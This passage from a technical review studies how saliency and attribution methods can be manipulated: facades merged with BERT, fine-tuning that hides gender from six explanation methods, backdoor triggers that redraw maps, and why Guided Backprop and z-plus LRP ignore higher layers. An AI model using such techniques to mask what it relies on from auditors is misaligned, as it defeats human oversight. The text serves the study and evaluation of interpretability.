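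Completeness is a better candidate. Suppose, for simplicity, that the quantity to explain is a class score, which is the sum of BERT's score $f$ and the facade's score $g$. The Integrated Gradients of the sum are then the sum of the two networks' attributions, and completeness applies to each network separately. For the facade, with a baseline in which every embedding is zero,

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(g)=g(x)-g(0)$$

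If the facade's score is about the same at both ends, its attributions add up to almost nothing. A facade that favours a single token can't hide large attributions behind this small total. Let $T$ be the sum of the absolute attributions and let a share $s$ of it, greater than one half, fall on the first token. The other tokens can cancel at most $(1-s)T$, so

$$T\le\frac{|g(x)-g(0)|}{2s-1}$$

On its own, the sentiment facade put 98.2 per cent of its Integrated Gradients attribution on the first token. At that share, the total is at most 4 per cent more than the change in the facade's score. BERT's attributions have to account for the whole change in BERT's score, so they dominate the map. (The argument is not in the paper, which applies the methods to the loss, where the two networks' attributions do not add up exactly.)

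This explanation has two gaps. First, the objective rewards uniform predictions on sentences but not on the all-zero baseline, so nothing keeps $g(0)$ close to $g(x)$. Second, a stop-word facade usually has several favoured tokens, whose attributions could be large and cancel one another, like those of income and taxes in the bank example. Integrated Gradients resisted this facade too, probably because the facade's training controls the gradient only at the input sentence, and most of the integration path lies elsewhere.

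Another experiment confirms that this resilience has limits. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to have small gradients before merging it with a facade. On sentiment analysis, Integrated Gradients then picked the first token in 47.8 per cent of sentences with the first-token facade, up from 2.8 per cent without the extra fine-tuning, and a stop word in 46.7 per cent with the stop-word facade, up from 10.0 per cent. Accuracy was about the same. Completeness still held, so it does not protect the map on its own. The result depends on how large the facade's attributions are compared with BERT's. On language inference, the same treatment raised the figures only to 5.6 and 6.2 per cent. The tables do not include the fine-tuned BERT without a facade, which would show whether its own map had already changed.

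After the merger, Integrated Gradients ranked the LSTM's first token highest slightly less often than before, but that token's average share of the attribution rose from 5.2 to 18.1 per cent. An attribution map can therefore change substantially even when the same token ranks highest.

### Penalising the gradient of one sensitive feature

Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues, in *You Shouldn’t Trust Me*, returned to fine-tuning but applied it to small networks that make decisions about people. To hide feature $j$, such as gender, they added a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to that feature, averaged over the $n$ people in the training data:

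$$\mathcal{L}'=\mathcal{L}+\frac{3}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial x_{ij}}\right|$$

The networks had up to nine hidden layers of 100 units each. The data came from four public datasets on income, credit, bank marketing and reoffending, with ten sensitive features in total. For each person, Dimanov and colleagues ranked the features by importance, so that shrinking every score equally would not count as a success.

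Dimanov and colleagues examined six methods, including LIME and SHAP. LIME changes the input at random, records the outputs and fits a simple linear model to them. SHAP estimates each feature's average contribution when added to different combinations of the others. They approximated SHAP by averaging gradients over paths from many baselines. The table gives the results for gender on the income dataset, averaged over ten networks with five hidden layers. The ranks appear to run from 0, the most important feature, to 13, the least important.

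| Method | Average rank of gender | People with gender in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 6.6 → 12.6 | 1,984.7 → 0.1 |
| Gradient times input | 4.3 → 11.5 | 4,485.0 → 3.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3.9 → 11.4 | 4,510.5 → 5.3 |
| Guided Backprop | 5.6 → 12.6 | 2,904.2 → 0.0 |
| SHAP | 4.5 → 12.0 | 3,821.1 → 0.1 |
| LIME | 4.4 → 10.6 | 4,029.1 → 28.6 |

Gender fell to near the bottom under every method. These figures are for the training data, but Dimanov and colleagues report that the effect carried over to people outside it. If all six methods are wrong, this is the broadest transfer in any of these experiments. It includes Guided Backprop, even though manipulating the gradient can in theory leave that method's output unchanged.

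However, the networks' predictions also changed. On the test data, accuracy fell by between 2.2 and 5.8 percentage points, depending on the dataset and feature. The modified network's predictions differed from the original's for 7 to 8 per cent of people in the bank data, about 10 to 11 per cent in the income data, and between 16 and 19 per cent in the other two datasets. By comparison, Wang and colleagues had changed 1 or 2 per cent of the predictions. With changes this large, some of the maps may have changed because the network actually relied less on gender.

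Dimanov and colleagues argue that the networks still used the sensitive feature and that the training had only flattened the derivatives. This is possible in principle, because if gender takes only the values 0 and 1, the output can be flat at both values and change between them. The gradient with respect to gender is then zero for everyone, although switching a person's gender would change the decision. Their evidence is that the modified networks were more accurate than networks trained with the sensitive feature held constant. This evidence is indirect, because they infer the use of one feature from overall accuracy.

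The breadth of the transfer counts against their interpretation. A jump between 0 and 1 would fool the plain gradient, but Integrated Gradients would usually cross the jump on its way from the baseline, and LIME compares outputs at different values of the feature, so both should have kept gender fairly high in the ranking. A simpler explanation is that fine-tuning shrank the 100 weights that connect gender to the first hidden layer. This would lower gender's score under all six methods and also reduce its real influence. Both explanations may be partly right, since LIME, which relies directly on the outputs, showed the smallest proportional drop in the number of people with gender in the top five. Dimanov and colleagues also plotted the average prediction as the sensitive feature varied, and acknowledge that a network's dependence on it can change significantly. The most useful figure would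 be the share of decisions that change when only the recorded gender is changed.

This does not affect their broader point about audits, that a low score for gender is poor evidence of fairness even when the score is correct. They measured six kinds of unfairness before and after the manipulation and found no consistent pattern; some networks became fairer and others less fair. A network that does not use a sensitive feature can still treat the groups differently, because other features carry the same information. Marital status, for instance, can reveal gender if the entry reads "husband" or "wife".

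LIME and SHAP use only a network's outputs, so Wang and colleagues expected misleading gradients to leave both methods unaffected. That should hold for a facade that hardly changes the outputs, although their paper did not test it. The LIME result shows that it doesn't hold for fine-tuning that changes the network's predictions. LIME and SHAP are also vulnerable because many of their artificial inputs look unlike real data. Sarpong and Commey describe a manipulation that makes a model discriminate on real people's data but not on such inputs.

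### Newer architectures

The evidence extends beyond convolutional networks to BERT, a transformer, but BERT is small by current standards. A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that altered the weights of a vision transformer or a language model and then compared several attribution methods. Recent attacks on transformers change the input instead. *eXIAA* (2025) altered images for a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer and measured the effect on saliency maps, Integrated Gradients and a variant of SHAP. In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) perturbed images to redirect the heatmaps of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text.

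## Tests that randomise weights or change the class

The manipulation experiments include few modified-backpropagation methods, so they provide little evidence about how these methods' maps respond when weights change. Researchers have studied that response with a cruder edit. They randomise a layer's weights, which destroys what the layer has learned, without trying to preserve the predictions. If a saliency map stays the same afterwards, it can't depend much on that layer. In another test, researchers leave the network unchanged and compute the map for a different class.

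### Randomising weights from the output down

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran the weight-randomisation test on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and on small networks for MNIST and FashionMNIST. In the cascading version, they replaced the weights of the top layer with random values, then those of the next layer as well, and so on down to the input. This took 17 steps for Inception v3. They also randomised single layers while leaving the rest as trained.

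Randomising the weights changed the plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps, but not those of Guided Backprop or Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the Guided Backprop map. In the maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks had been randomised, and the absolute scores still resembled the original ones. However, the rank correlation between the signed scores and the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Adebayo and colleagues attribute the remaining resemblance to the multiplication with the image, whose structure dominates the product whatever the gradient is.

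How well Grad-CAM does depends on the measure. By the structural similarity index (SSIM), Grad-CAM's maps on Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as Guided Backprop's did.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly permuted labels until they had memorised more than 95 per cent of the training set. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps of these networks differed substantially from those of normally trained networks. The Guided Backprop maps changed too, but they still had positive scores over most of a handwritten digit, so a viewer could mistake them for sensible explanations.

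In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) found a bug in the code behind the 2018 test that kept the Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical even when the randomisation reached the early layers. In their own test on VGG-16, Guided Backprop's map did not change when they randomised the last layer, and it stayed very similar when they also randomised convolutional layers. Guided Backprop's map therefore still hardly depends on higher layers, but it is wrong to say that it depends on no layer.

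Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) extended the finding to other methods in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*. They treated random weights as a software bug and concluded that methods that modify backpropagation and add up only positive contributions can't reveal it, because these methods do not respond to the parameters of higher layers.

The same methods seemed to do well at another task in that paper, which used a small network that tells birds from dogs. When every training bird had a sky background and every dog a bamboo forest, all the methods gave the background high attribution. In one comparison, Guided Backprop scored 0.82 and the plain gradient 0.83, where 1 is a perfect match with the reference. But that reference included the method's own map of the background without the animal, so a method that traced the outlines in any picture, regardless of the network, would also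 have scored well.

### Products of non-negative matrices

Sixt and colleagues explain the insensitivity of the z-plus rule with a property of matrices. Within one layer, the rule is a multiplication: the relevance of the lower units is $r_l = Z_l\, r_{l+1}$, where each column of $Z_l$ lists the shares in which one upper unit passes its relevance down. Across $n$ layers, a starting signal $v$ at the top becomes

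$$r_0 = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n\, v$$

The z-plus rule drops negative contributions, so no entry of any $Z_l$ is negative. Suppose that each layer has two units and that every upper unit takes two-thirds of its positive input from the unit directly below and one-third from the other:

$$Z=\begin{pmatrix}2/3 & 1/3\\ 1/3 & 2/3\end{pmatrix}$$

Let one class start with all its relevance on the left unit and another with all of it on the right. Their signals then develop as follows:

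| Layers passed | Starting from (1, 0) | Starting from (0, 1) | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.667, 0.333) | (0.333, 0.667) | 0.800 |
| 2 | (0.556, 0.444) | (0.444, 0.556) | 0.976 |
| 3 | (0.519, 0.481) | (0.481, 0.519) | 0.997 |

Every layer averages the two units and shrinks the difference between the signals to a third. In the limit, both columns of the product equal (½, ½). A matrix whose columns are all multiples of one vector has rank one, and it sends every starting signal in the same direction:

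$$\lim_{n\to\infty} Z^n v=\frac{v_1+v_2}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

Only the total of the starting signal still affects the map, and it only scales the map's values. Since software rescales a map before displaying it, the maps for the two classes would look the same. If the total is negative, the map keeps its pattern but its sign reverses. Sixt and colleagues sometimes saw this reversal when they randomised the last layer.

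By contrast, if each layer rotated the signal by 45 degrees, signals that started from (1, 0) and (0, 1) would still be at right angles after any number of layers. The matrix for this rotation has a negative entry. The matrices used to compute the plain gradient are not rotations, but they also contain negative entries, and Sixt and colleagues write that the gradient does not converge in this way.

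Their theorem covers any sequence of non-negative matrices that converges to a limit with no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. Two non-negative columns are at right angles only if the corresponding upper units draw on entirely separate lower units, leaving nothing to average. This happens in convolutional layers, where units at distant positions receive input from different parts of the picture. The signals then converge at each position first, and across the whole picture only as overlapping filters connect more positions.

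The theorem concerns infinitely many layers, and convergence may be too slow to matter in a network with 16. To measure how fast it happens, Sixt and colleagues simulated random matrices with the dimensions of VGG-16's layers, treating each filter as if it covered a single position. The non-negative matrices converged exponentially fast, and after seven multiplications the signals agreed to within the precision of the computer's arithmetic.

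### Convergence in trained networks

Sixt and colleagues devised a measure for trained networks that does not require changing their weights. They replaced the relevance at a high layer with two random signals, propagated both down using the attribution method's own rule, and recorded the cosine similarity between them at each layer. They used five random signals on each of 200 images, which gave 1,000 paths per network. In convolutional layers, they calculated the cosine similarity separately at each spatial position.

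| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| LRP z-plus, PatternNet | At least 0.99, reached fastest | At least 0.99, reached fastest |
| PatternAttribution | At least 0.99, reached more slowly | At least 0.99, reached more slowly |
| LRP with α = 2, β = 1 | At least 0.99 | At least 0.99 |
| LRP with α = 5, β = 4 | Weaker convergence | Considerable convergence |
| Guided Backprop, DeconvNet, RectGrad | At least 0.99 | At least 0.99 |
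| LRP epsilon | No convergence | No convergence |
| DeepLIFT | No convergence | No convergence |

PatternNet replaces the weights with patterns estimated from data, and PatternAttribution multiplies the weights by those patterns. RectGrad is a stricter variant of Guided Backprop that discards most of the signal at each ReLU. The effect needs little depth. In a third network, with only four convolutional and two fully connected layers, the median cosine for the z-plus rule was above 0.999999.

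The alpha-beta rule shows that a few negative entries are not enough to prevent convergence. In the usual setting, α = 2 and β = 1, positive contributions still outweigh negative ones. With α = 5 and β = 4, the rule converged less on VGG-16 but produced noisier maps.

DeepLIFT is the only modified-backpropagation method in the comparison that escapes. It compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input, such as a blurred picture, and distributes the difference in the class score. It tracks positive and negative relevance separately, and for a linear layer whose inputs have risen relative to the reference, the rule for positive relevance is

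$$r^+_{l} = (W^+)^{\!\top} r^+_{l+1} + (W^-)^{\!\top} r^-_{l+1}$$

where $W^+$ and $W^-$ hold the positive and negative weights. Negative relevance that passes through a negative weight becomes positive, so the two streams keep mixing. Sixt and colleagues tested whether the mixing matters by removing it, so that positive relevance passed only through positive weights and negative relevance only through negative ones. The altered DeepLIFT converged as fast as the z-plus rule. (In the first layers of ResNet-50 the calculation broke down numerically.) This is good evidence for the explanation, because the two versions differ in exactly the step that the theorem points to.

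Composite LRP also avoids part of the problem. It uses the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers, where Sixt and colleagues found no convergence, and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers, where convergence began at once. The result depends on the architecture. In VGG-16, the fully connected layers can control where in the picture the convolutional layers put the relevance, so the maps changed when the weights were randomised. They changed mostly in brightness, because the fully connected layers could strengthen or weaken regions but could not pick out different details within a region. In ResNet-50, every position receives the same gradient from above, and the convolutions below then mix positions on a grid of only 7 by 7, so composite LRP still converged across the whole picture.

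This distinction also limits what the cosine measure proves. The measure compares the channels at one position at a time, so two maps can have a cosine of 1 at every position and still highlight opposite corners of the image. Testing whether two maps coincide requires comparing them across the whole image.

### Explaining another class

Sixt and colleagues computed one map for the correct class of an image and another for a randomly chosen class. The SSIM between the two maps was very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. For a picture of a Persian cat and a King Charles spaniel, the VGG-16 z-plus maps for the two animals, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, had an L1 difference of 0.000371. In the two-class example with eight weights, the cosine between the z-plus maps was already 0.98, and a deep network repeats the same averaging many times.

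Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation*, made a similar comparison on two benchmark datasets and found that most modified-backpropagation maps hardly change with the class label. They were introducing a rival method, MIP-IN, which they report is very sensitive to the class. MIP-IN works down from the output, fitting a function for each layer that reconstructs the layer's activations from the signal above. So a method can aim to reconstruct the input and still separate the classes, provided that the signal from the output keeps its influence as it passes down through the layers.

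Other researchers had already noticed the lack of class sensitivity and tried to fix it with contrastive LRP, which scales the z-plus maps for one class and for all other classes to the same total, then subtracts the second from the first. In the example with the 2-by-2 matrix, subtracting the two signals after three layers leaves (0.037, −0.037). Rescaled for display, this difference looks strongly class-dependent, although the two original maps share 96 per cent of their relevance. After 13 such layers, the number of convolutional layers in VGG-16, the difference would be less than a millionth. Sixt and colleagues accept that subtraction increases class sensitivity but conclude that the underlying convergence remains.

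They suggest several reasons why so few people had noticed the problem. Most pictures in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet show a single kind of object, so there is no second class to explain. It is also easy to blame an odd map on the network rather than the saliency method. And for some purposes the insensitivity may do no harm. In brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, for example, low-level features alone can be predictive and the image contains no competing class.

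### Guided Backprop as image recovery

The matrix theorem does not apply to Guided Backprop, which keeps negative weights but blocks negative signals at each ReLU. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) offered an explanation for this method. According to Adebayo and colleagues, they showed that Guided Backprop and DeconvNet partially recover the input image. Nie and colleagues assumed independent Gaussian weights with a mean of zero.

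The core of the argument takes one hidden layer. A unit with weight vector $w$ is on if $w\cdot x>0$, that is, if $w$ points to the same side as the image $x$. Averaged over random Gaussian weights with standard deviation σ, the weight vectors of the units that are on give

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,w\,\mathbf 1(w\cdot x>0)\,\big]=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert}$$

which is the image itself, up to scale. The plain gradient adds up the same vectors, but multiplies each by the signal from above, which is as often negative as positive, and the contributions cancel. Guided Backprop keeps only the positive signals. Its sum therefore approaches the image when there are enough units, whatever class the signals came from.

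Eight units are enough to show the effect. Let their weight vectors have length 1 and point in evenly spaced directions, with the input at (1, 0). The four units at ±22.5 and ±67.5 degrees from the input are active. Suppose class A sends a signal of 1 to the units at +22.5 and −67.5 degrees and −1 to the other two active units, while class B sends the opposite signals.

| Method | Map for class A | Map for class B | Cosine |
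|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (0, −1.08) | (0, 1.08) | −1 |
| Guided Backprop | (1.31, −0.54) | (1.31, 0.54) | 0.71 |

The gradients of the two classes are opposites, and both are at right angles to the input. Both Guided Backprop maps are within 22.5 degrees of the input.

Trained weights are not Gaussian, so the theory describes an untrained network and can only suggest what happens in a trained one. Adebayo and colleagues offer a complementary account based on convolution, using a network with a single 3-by-3 filter whose outputs pass through a ReLU and are summed to give the score. In a uniform region, the same ReLUs are active around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the gradient changes because different ReLUs are active. Some saliency methods therefore behave much like an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that uses no trained network.

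However, a map can resemble the image and still depend on training. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), by Yona and Greenfeld, repeats the randomisation test on pictures that contain two objects, such as a digit and a shape, only one of which determines the label. The trained network's maps highlighted the relevant object and differed from those of a random network. Both Guided Backprop and the plain gradient passed this version of the test, so the outcome depends on the task. This does not contradict the finding about higher layers, because a network trained to recognise digits and one trained to recognise shapes differ in every layer, including the lower ones that Guided Backprop does depend on.

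### What randomisation leaves intact

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), several of whom had introduced LRP, defend the methods that fail randomisation tests. On 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of each image, one after another, with patches from a blurred copy. The predicted probability fell considerably further when the patches were chosen by Guided Backprop and several LRP variants than when they were chosen by the plain gradient, gradient times input or Integrated Gradients. This conflicts with the randomisation tests, because methods that ignore much of the network would be unlikely to be better at finding what it relies on.

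Part of their answer is that the similarity measure rewards noise. SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant. Pure noise has a covariance of zero and so gets almost the best possible result in the test. Suppose that randomising the weights left a method's real content untouched, but that each map also contained independent noise with twice the standard deviation of that content. The factor would be about 0.2, and the method would appear highly sensitive. Binder and colleagues prove that rank correlation and the normalised squared error have the same weakness. Since gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, nobody can tell from the score how much of the change came from the random weights.

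The argument is a convincing reason not to rank methods by their scores. Noise makes two maps less alike, so it may give the gradient a better score than it deserves, but it can't explain a similarity close to 1 for Guided Backprop or the z-plus rule.

For those methods, Binder and colleagues argue that maps should stay somewhat similar after randomisation. If the intact lower layers don't respond to a pixel, no function built on top of them can respond to it either, so a faithful map should give that pixel a low score both before and after randomisation. They illustrate this on VGG-16 by randomising everything above layer 12 and applying a composite LRP that favours positive weights strongly in the lower convolutional layers and less in the higher ones, with the epsilon rule (ε = 0) in the fully connected layers. A hat, a flagstick and the outline of a fish still stood out, while a lake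 and grass still scored low. Sixt and colleagues had seen much the same in composite LRP on VGG-16, but they took the persistent structure as a symptom of convergence, whereas Binder and colleagues regard it as information about the lower layers.

Skip connections preserve even more, because each block in a ResNet adds its output to its input, so the signal can bypass a block whose weights are random. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer near the top of ResNet-34, the scores of the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original scores. The LRP map also hardly changed, which was correct because the network had hardly changed. When they separated the relevance by path, the part that came through the skip connection was practically constant, and only the weaker part that came through the random weights changed. This objection is strongest against tests that randomise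 a single inner layer. A cascading test also randomises the final layer, after which there is no reason to expect the class scores to resemble the original ones. VGG-16 has no skip connections, so that part of the objection does not apply to it.

Their most general argument concerns large activations. Take a unit with random weights and two groups of inputs, where every input in the strong group is at least $K$ times as large as any in the weak group. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the weak group's total exceeds it is at most

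$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{1}{K}\sqrt{\frac{n_{\text{weak}}}{n_{\text{strong}}}}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs in a group. For groups of equal size and $K=10$, this is about 3 per cent. With ten times as many weak inputs, it rises to about 10 per cent. Regions that strongly activate the last intact layer will therefore probably dominate the output of the random layers above, and a good map should go on highlighting them.

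The theorem covers a single unit, and Binder and colleagues rely on example maps to extend the argument to a whole network. It also concerns the size of the contributions, not their sign, which random weights do scramble. This fits the mixed result for gradient times input, whose absolute scores persisted while its signs became random. Under the z-plus rule, the scores within one map are all positive or all negative, so even before the weights are randomised, the map lacks the variation in sign, which is the part of an explanation that depends most on the higher layers.

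Changing the class avoids most of these objections because the network stays as it was trained. Large activations can explain why the maps for two classes highlight the same objects, but they can hardly explain why the maps for a cat and a dog in one photograph are equal to three decimal places. The occlusion results do not show whether a method uses the class score, because in a picture with one main object the most active region is also the best evidence for the correct class. The same test on pictures with two objects would be more informative. Sixt and colleagues also cite an experiment that removed the highest-scoring pixels and retrained the network, in which Guided Backprop and Integrated Gradients both did worse than a random ranking.

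Binder and colleagues agree that a large change in a model should change its explanation. They accept the randomisation test as a yes-or-no check for whether the weights affect the map, but reject it as a way to rank the methods that pass. By that standard, the composite LRP maps of VGG-16 pass, but a z-plus map that changes only in scale when the last layer is randomised still fails for that layer.

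### The alignment account

A more recent theory tries to cover both families of rules. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, classify Guided Backprop, RectGrad and the z-plus rule as negative filtering rules. Such a rule removes terms from the ordinary backward pass in a way that increases the inner product between the signal and the activations of the layer it reaches. For Guided Backprop this is easy to check. If $a$ is the vector of activations in the lower layer, the inner product for the plain gradient is

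$$\sum_{k\ \text{on}} z_k r_k$$

where $z_k>0$ is the argument of the upper unit $k$ and $r_k$ is the signal that arrives there. Dropping the terms with a negative $r_k$ can only make the sum larger.

A larger inner product doesn't guarantee a smaller angle, since the signal may just have become longer, so two theorems complete the argument. The first generalises the recovery result of Nie and colleagues. It shows that in a network with one hidden layer and enough units, every negative filtering rule approximately returns the input if the random weights favour no direction, even if they aren't Gaussian. The second shows how alignment can build up over several layers. If the hidden units' weight vectors are orthogonal and equally long, a signal that matches the hidden layer's activations produces a map closer to the input than a random signal does. Alignment in one layer therefore helps alignment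 in the next, and random weights near the output don't stop this.

Zheng and colleagues tested this on VGG-16 by replacing the ordinary gradient rule with a filtering rule, one layer at a time from the top. The cosine similarity between the map and the image rose as they replaced more layers. It rose further in a network with random weights than in the trained one, whose weight vectors are less orthogonal and vary more in length. The trained network's maps lost leaves and branches in the background but kept the edges of the bird. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the background not activating units in the higher layers, which filters it out during the backward pass. If so, the maps show which input information the network uses, not how important each pixel is to one class.

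They also tried to distinguish their account from its rivals. To test the matrix theorem, they set most of the weights in the higher layers to zero instead of randomising them, for example by keeping only 0.25 per cent of the inputs to a fully connected layer. The maps deteriorated far more than with random weights. They take this as a refutation, because they read the theorem as predicting that no change to the top layers matters. But the theorem does not cover matrices with empty or orthogonal columns, and deleting nearly all the weights is likely to produce such matrices. For the z-plus rule, the result is therefore consistent with both theories.

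To challenge the argument from large activations, they started the backward pass from only the strongest 10 per cent of a layer's active units, and then from only the weakest 10 per cent. The two maps differed when the pass started from low layers, but both matched the original when it started from higher layers. This counts against the idea that large activations in the higher layers keep the map from changing. It doesn't favour alignment over the matrix theorem for the z-plus rule, since convergence to rank one also predicts the same map from any set of starting units. The alignment account has the clearer advantage for Guided Backprop and RectGrad, which the matrix theorem doesn't cover.

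There is weaker evidence that the maps record what the network uses. Zheng and colleagues fed Guided Backprop maps back into a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, as if they were images. The decision stayed nearly the same for some images and changed a lot for others, and the network made fewer errors on the images whose decisions were stable. The maps evidently contain information that a classifier can use, but so would any rough copy of the image, including the copies that filtering rules produce from a network with random weights.

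## Does resistance to manipulation show robustness or insensitivity?

A saliency map can remain stable under manipulation because it tracks the evidence the network relies on, which has not changed. It can also remain stable because it hardly depends on the weights that did change, in which case its stability does not show robustness. Guided Backprop and LRP with the z-plus rule are the most likely candidates for this insensitivity, since their maps change little when the weights in the higher layers are randomized or a different class is explained.

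### What insensitivity prevents

Let $u$ be the weights of the lower layers and $v$ those of the higher layers. For a completely insensitive method, the map of class $c$ has the form

$$h_c(x;u,v)=s_c\,m(x;u)$$

where $s_c$ is a single number and the pattern $m$ depends only on the image and the lower layers. After rescaling for display, only $m$ and the sign of $s_c$ matter, so changing $v$ can't move the bright regions. No edit to any layer can swap the maps of two classes either, because both classes have the same pattern before and after the edit.

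If a method's original maps for two classes are identical, it would look completely robust to a swap attack by one measure and completely fooled by another, even before any fine-tuning. The swap penalty used by Heo and colleagues compares each class's new map with the other class's old one, so it would start at zero. The fooling success rate requires the map to move away from its original, so by that measure the attack fails on every image. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* avoids thresholds and reports the distance between the actual map and the manipulator's target. For a swap, that distance would also start at zero, which would indicate complete success.

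Nothing protects the pattern $m$ itself. In the earlier matrix example, every upper unit sends two-thirds of its relevance to the unit directly below and one-third to the other. Suppose we stack four such layers, then change one layer so that its left upper unit sends 80 per cent of its relevance to the lower right unit and its right upper unit sends 90 per cent there. The table gives the resulting maps for a class that starts with all its relevance on the left and a class that starts with all of it on the right.

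| Layer changed | Class that starts on the left | Class that starts on the right |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0.506, 0.494) | (0.494, 0.506) |
| Top | (0.489, 0.511) | (0.485, 0.515) |
| Bottom | (0.152, 0.848) | (0.148, 0.852) |

The edit changes the maps by less than 2 percentage points at the top of the network and by about 35 at the bottom. The maps for the two classes change together, so they remain as hard to tell apart as before. An attack through the lower layers can therefore put a false pattern on every map even if the higher layers have almost no influence.

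Convolutional networks fit the formula only roughly. In the convergence that Sixt and colleagues describe, distant positions mix last, so the higher layers can keep some control over how much relevance each region gets. Random weights rarely reveal this control, because a dense layer has thousands of units and their effects on the relevance of each region mostly cancel out. These effects need not cancel if someone chooses the weights deliberately.

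Suppose all 49 cells of a 7-by-7 grid are equally active and have equal positive weights into the dense layer above. The z-plus rule then gives the 24 border cells 49 per cent of the relevance. If a manipulator multiplies the border cells' weights by ten, their share rises to 240/265, or 91 per cent. Pairs of units that cancel each other, like those in the two-class example, could keep this change from affecting the output. A map that changes little when the higher layers are randomised may therefore still change when the same layers are deliberately edited. The finding that z-plus maps deteriorate when most of the higher weights are zero also supports this.

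A manipulator with enough freedom could make the map depend on the class again, because convergence requires the upper units to share lower units. A network built from two separate pathways, like the merged text models with their blocks of zeros, could send one class's relevance to the left of the picture and another's to the right. The claim that insensitive maps resist class-specific manipulation therefore applies only to networks close to ordinary trained ones.

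### Direct tests on z-plus LRP and Guided Backprop

Anders and colleagues tested z-plus LRP directly and made its maps show the number 42. Whatever insensitivity the rule has does not prevent manipulation that makes its maps uninformative.

Their rule for the first layer may have helped the attack. Under the ordinary z-plus rule, a pixel with the value zero gets no relevance. Anders and colleagues instead used a rule for bounded inputs, in which a pixel $x$ with weight $w$, lowest possible value $l$ and highest possible value $h$ contributes

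$$w^+(x-l)+|w^-|(h-x)$$

Here $w^-$ is the negative part of the weight. A pixel at its lowest value still contributes $|w^-|(h-l)$, so black background pixels can also be highlighted. This makes it easier to draw a fixed shape over the empty space around a handwritten digit.

The experiment does not settle the class-specific claim, because every image had the same target regardless of its class and fine-tuning could change all layers at once. If the z-plus maps had already converged in these networks, as Sixt and colleagues found even with six layers, most of the change must have come through the lower layers or through a shift of relevance between positions, but nobody measured which.

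*Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* gives some further evidence on propagation-based methods. It tests a method that uses LRP relevance to weight the feature maps of a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10. After fine-tuning, a small square in the corner of a picture, covering 1.6 per cent of it, made the saliency map show a square too. The mean squared distance from the target map was 0.057, compared with 0.043 for Grad-CAM and 0.120 for the plain gradient. A single network could also learn four triggers, each with a different target shape. But the method resembles Grad-CAM more than pixel-level LRP, because it stops at the feature maps and skips the lower layers, where most of the averaging takes place.

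A brief search found no experiment that changed a network's weights to target Guided Backprop, and none that tried to swap two classes' maps under either Guided Backprop or pure z-plus LRP. The closest result is the tabular experiment by Dimanov and colleagues, which lowered gender's rank under Guided Backprop but may also have lowered the network's actual reliance on gender. The idea that these two methods resist class-specific manipulation because they are insensitive is, for now, a prediction from theory.

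### A ceiling on the swap score

Anyone who tested the prediction with the swap score of Heo and colleagues would run into the ceiling mentioned earlier, which follows from the score's definition. For one class, the score is

$$t=\rho(h_1',h_2)-\rho(h_1',h_1)$$

where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the original maps of the two classes, $h_1'$ is the new map of class 1 and $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation. A map counts as fooled if $t$ is at least 0.5.

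The following derivation comes from none of the papers. Spearman's correlation is the ordinary correlation of the ranks. Replace each map by the list of its pixels' ranks, subtract the mean and scale the list to length 1. Call the resulting vectors $a$ for $h_1$, $b$ for $h_2$ and $y$ for $h_1'$. Each correlation is now a dot product. If $r=a\cdot b$ is the correlation between the two original maps, then

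$$t=y\cdot b-y\cdot a=y\cdot(b-a)\le\lVert b-a\rVert=\sqrt{2-2r}$$

The inequality holds because a dot product with a vector of length 1 cannot exceed the length of the other vector. A perfect swap has $y=b$ and scores $1-r$. For the ceiling to reach 0.5, $2-2r$ must be at least 0.25, so $r$ must be at most 0.875.

| Correlation r of the original maps | Score of a perfect swap | Highest score any map could reach |
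|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.77 |
| 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.32 |

With $r=0.95$, a manipulator who exchanged the two maps perfectly would score 0.05, a tenth of the threshold. No other map could score above 0.32, so the success rate would be zero however the manipulator changed the network, and the method would look immune to swapping in a results table.

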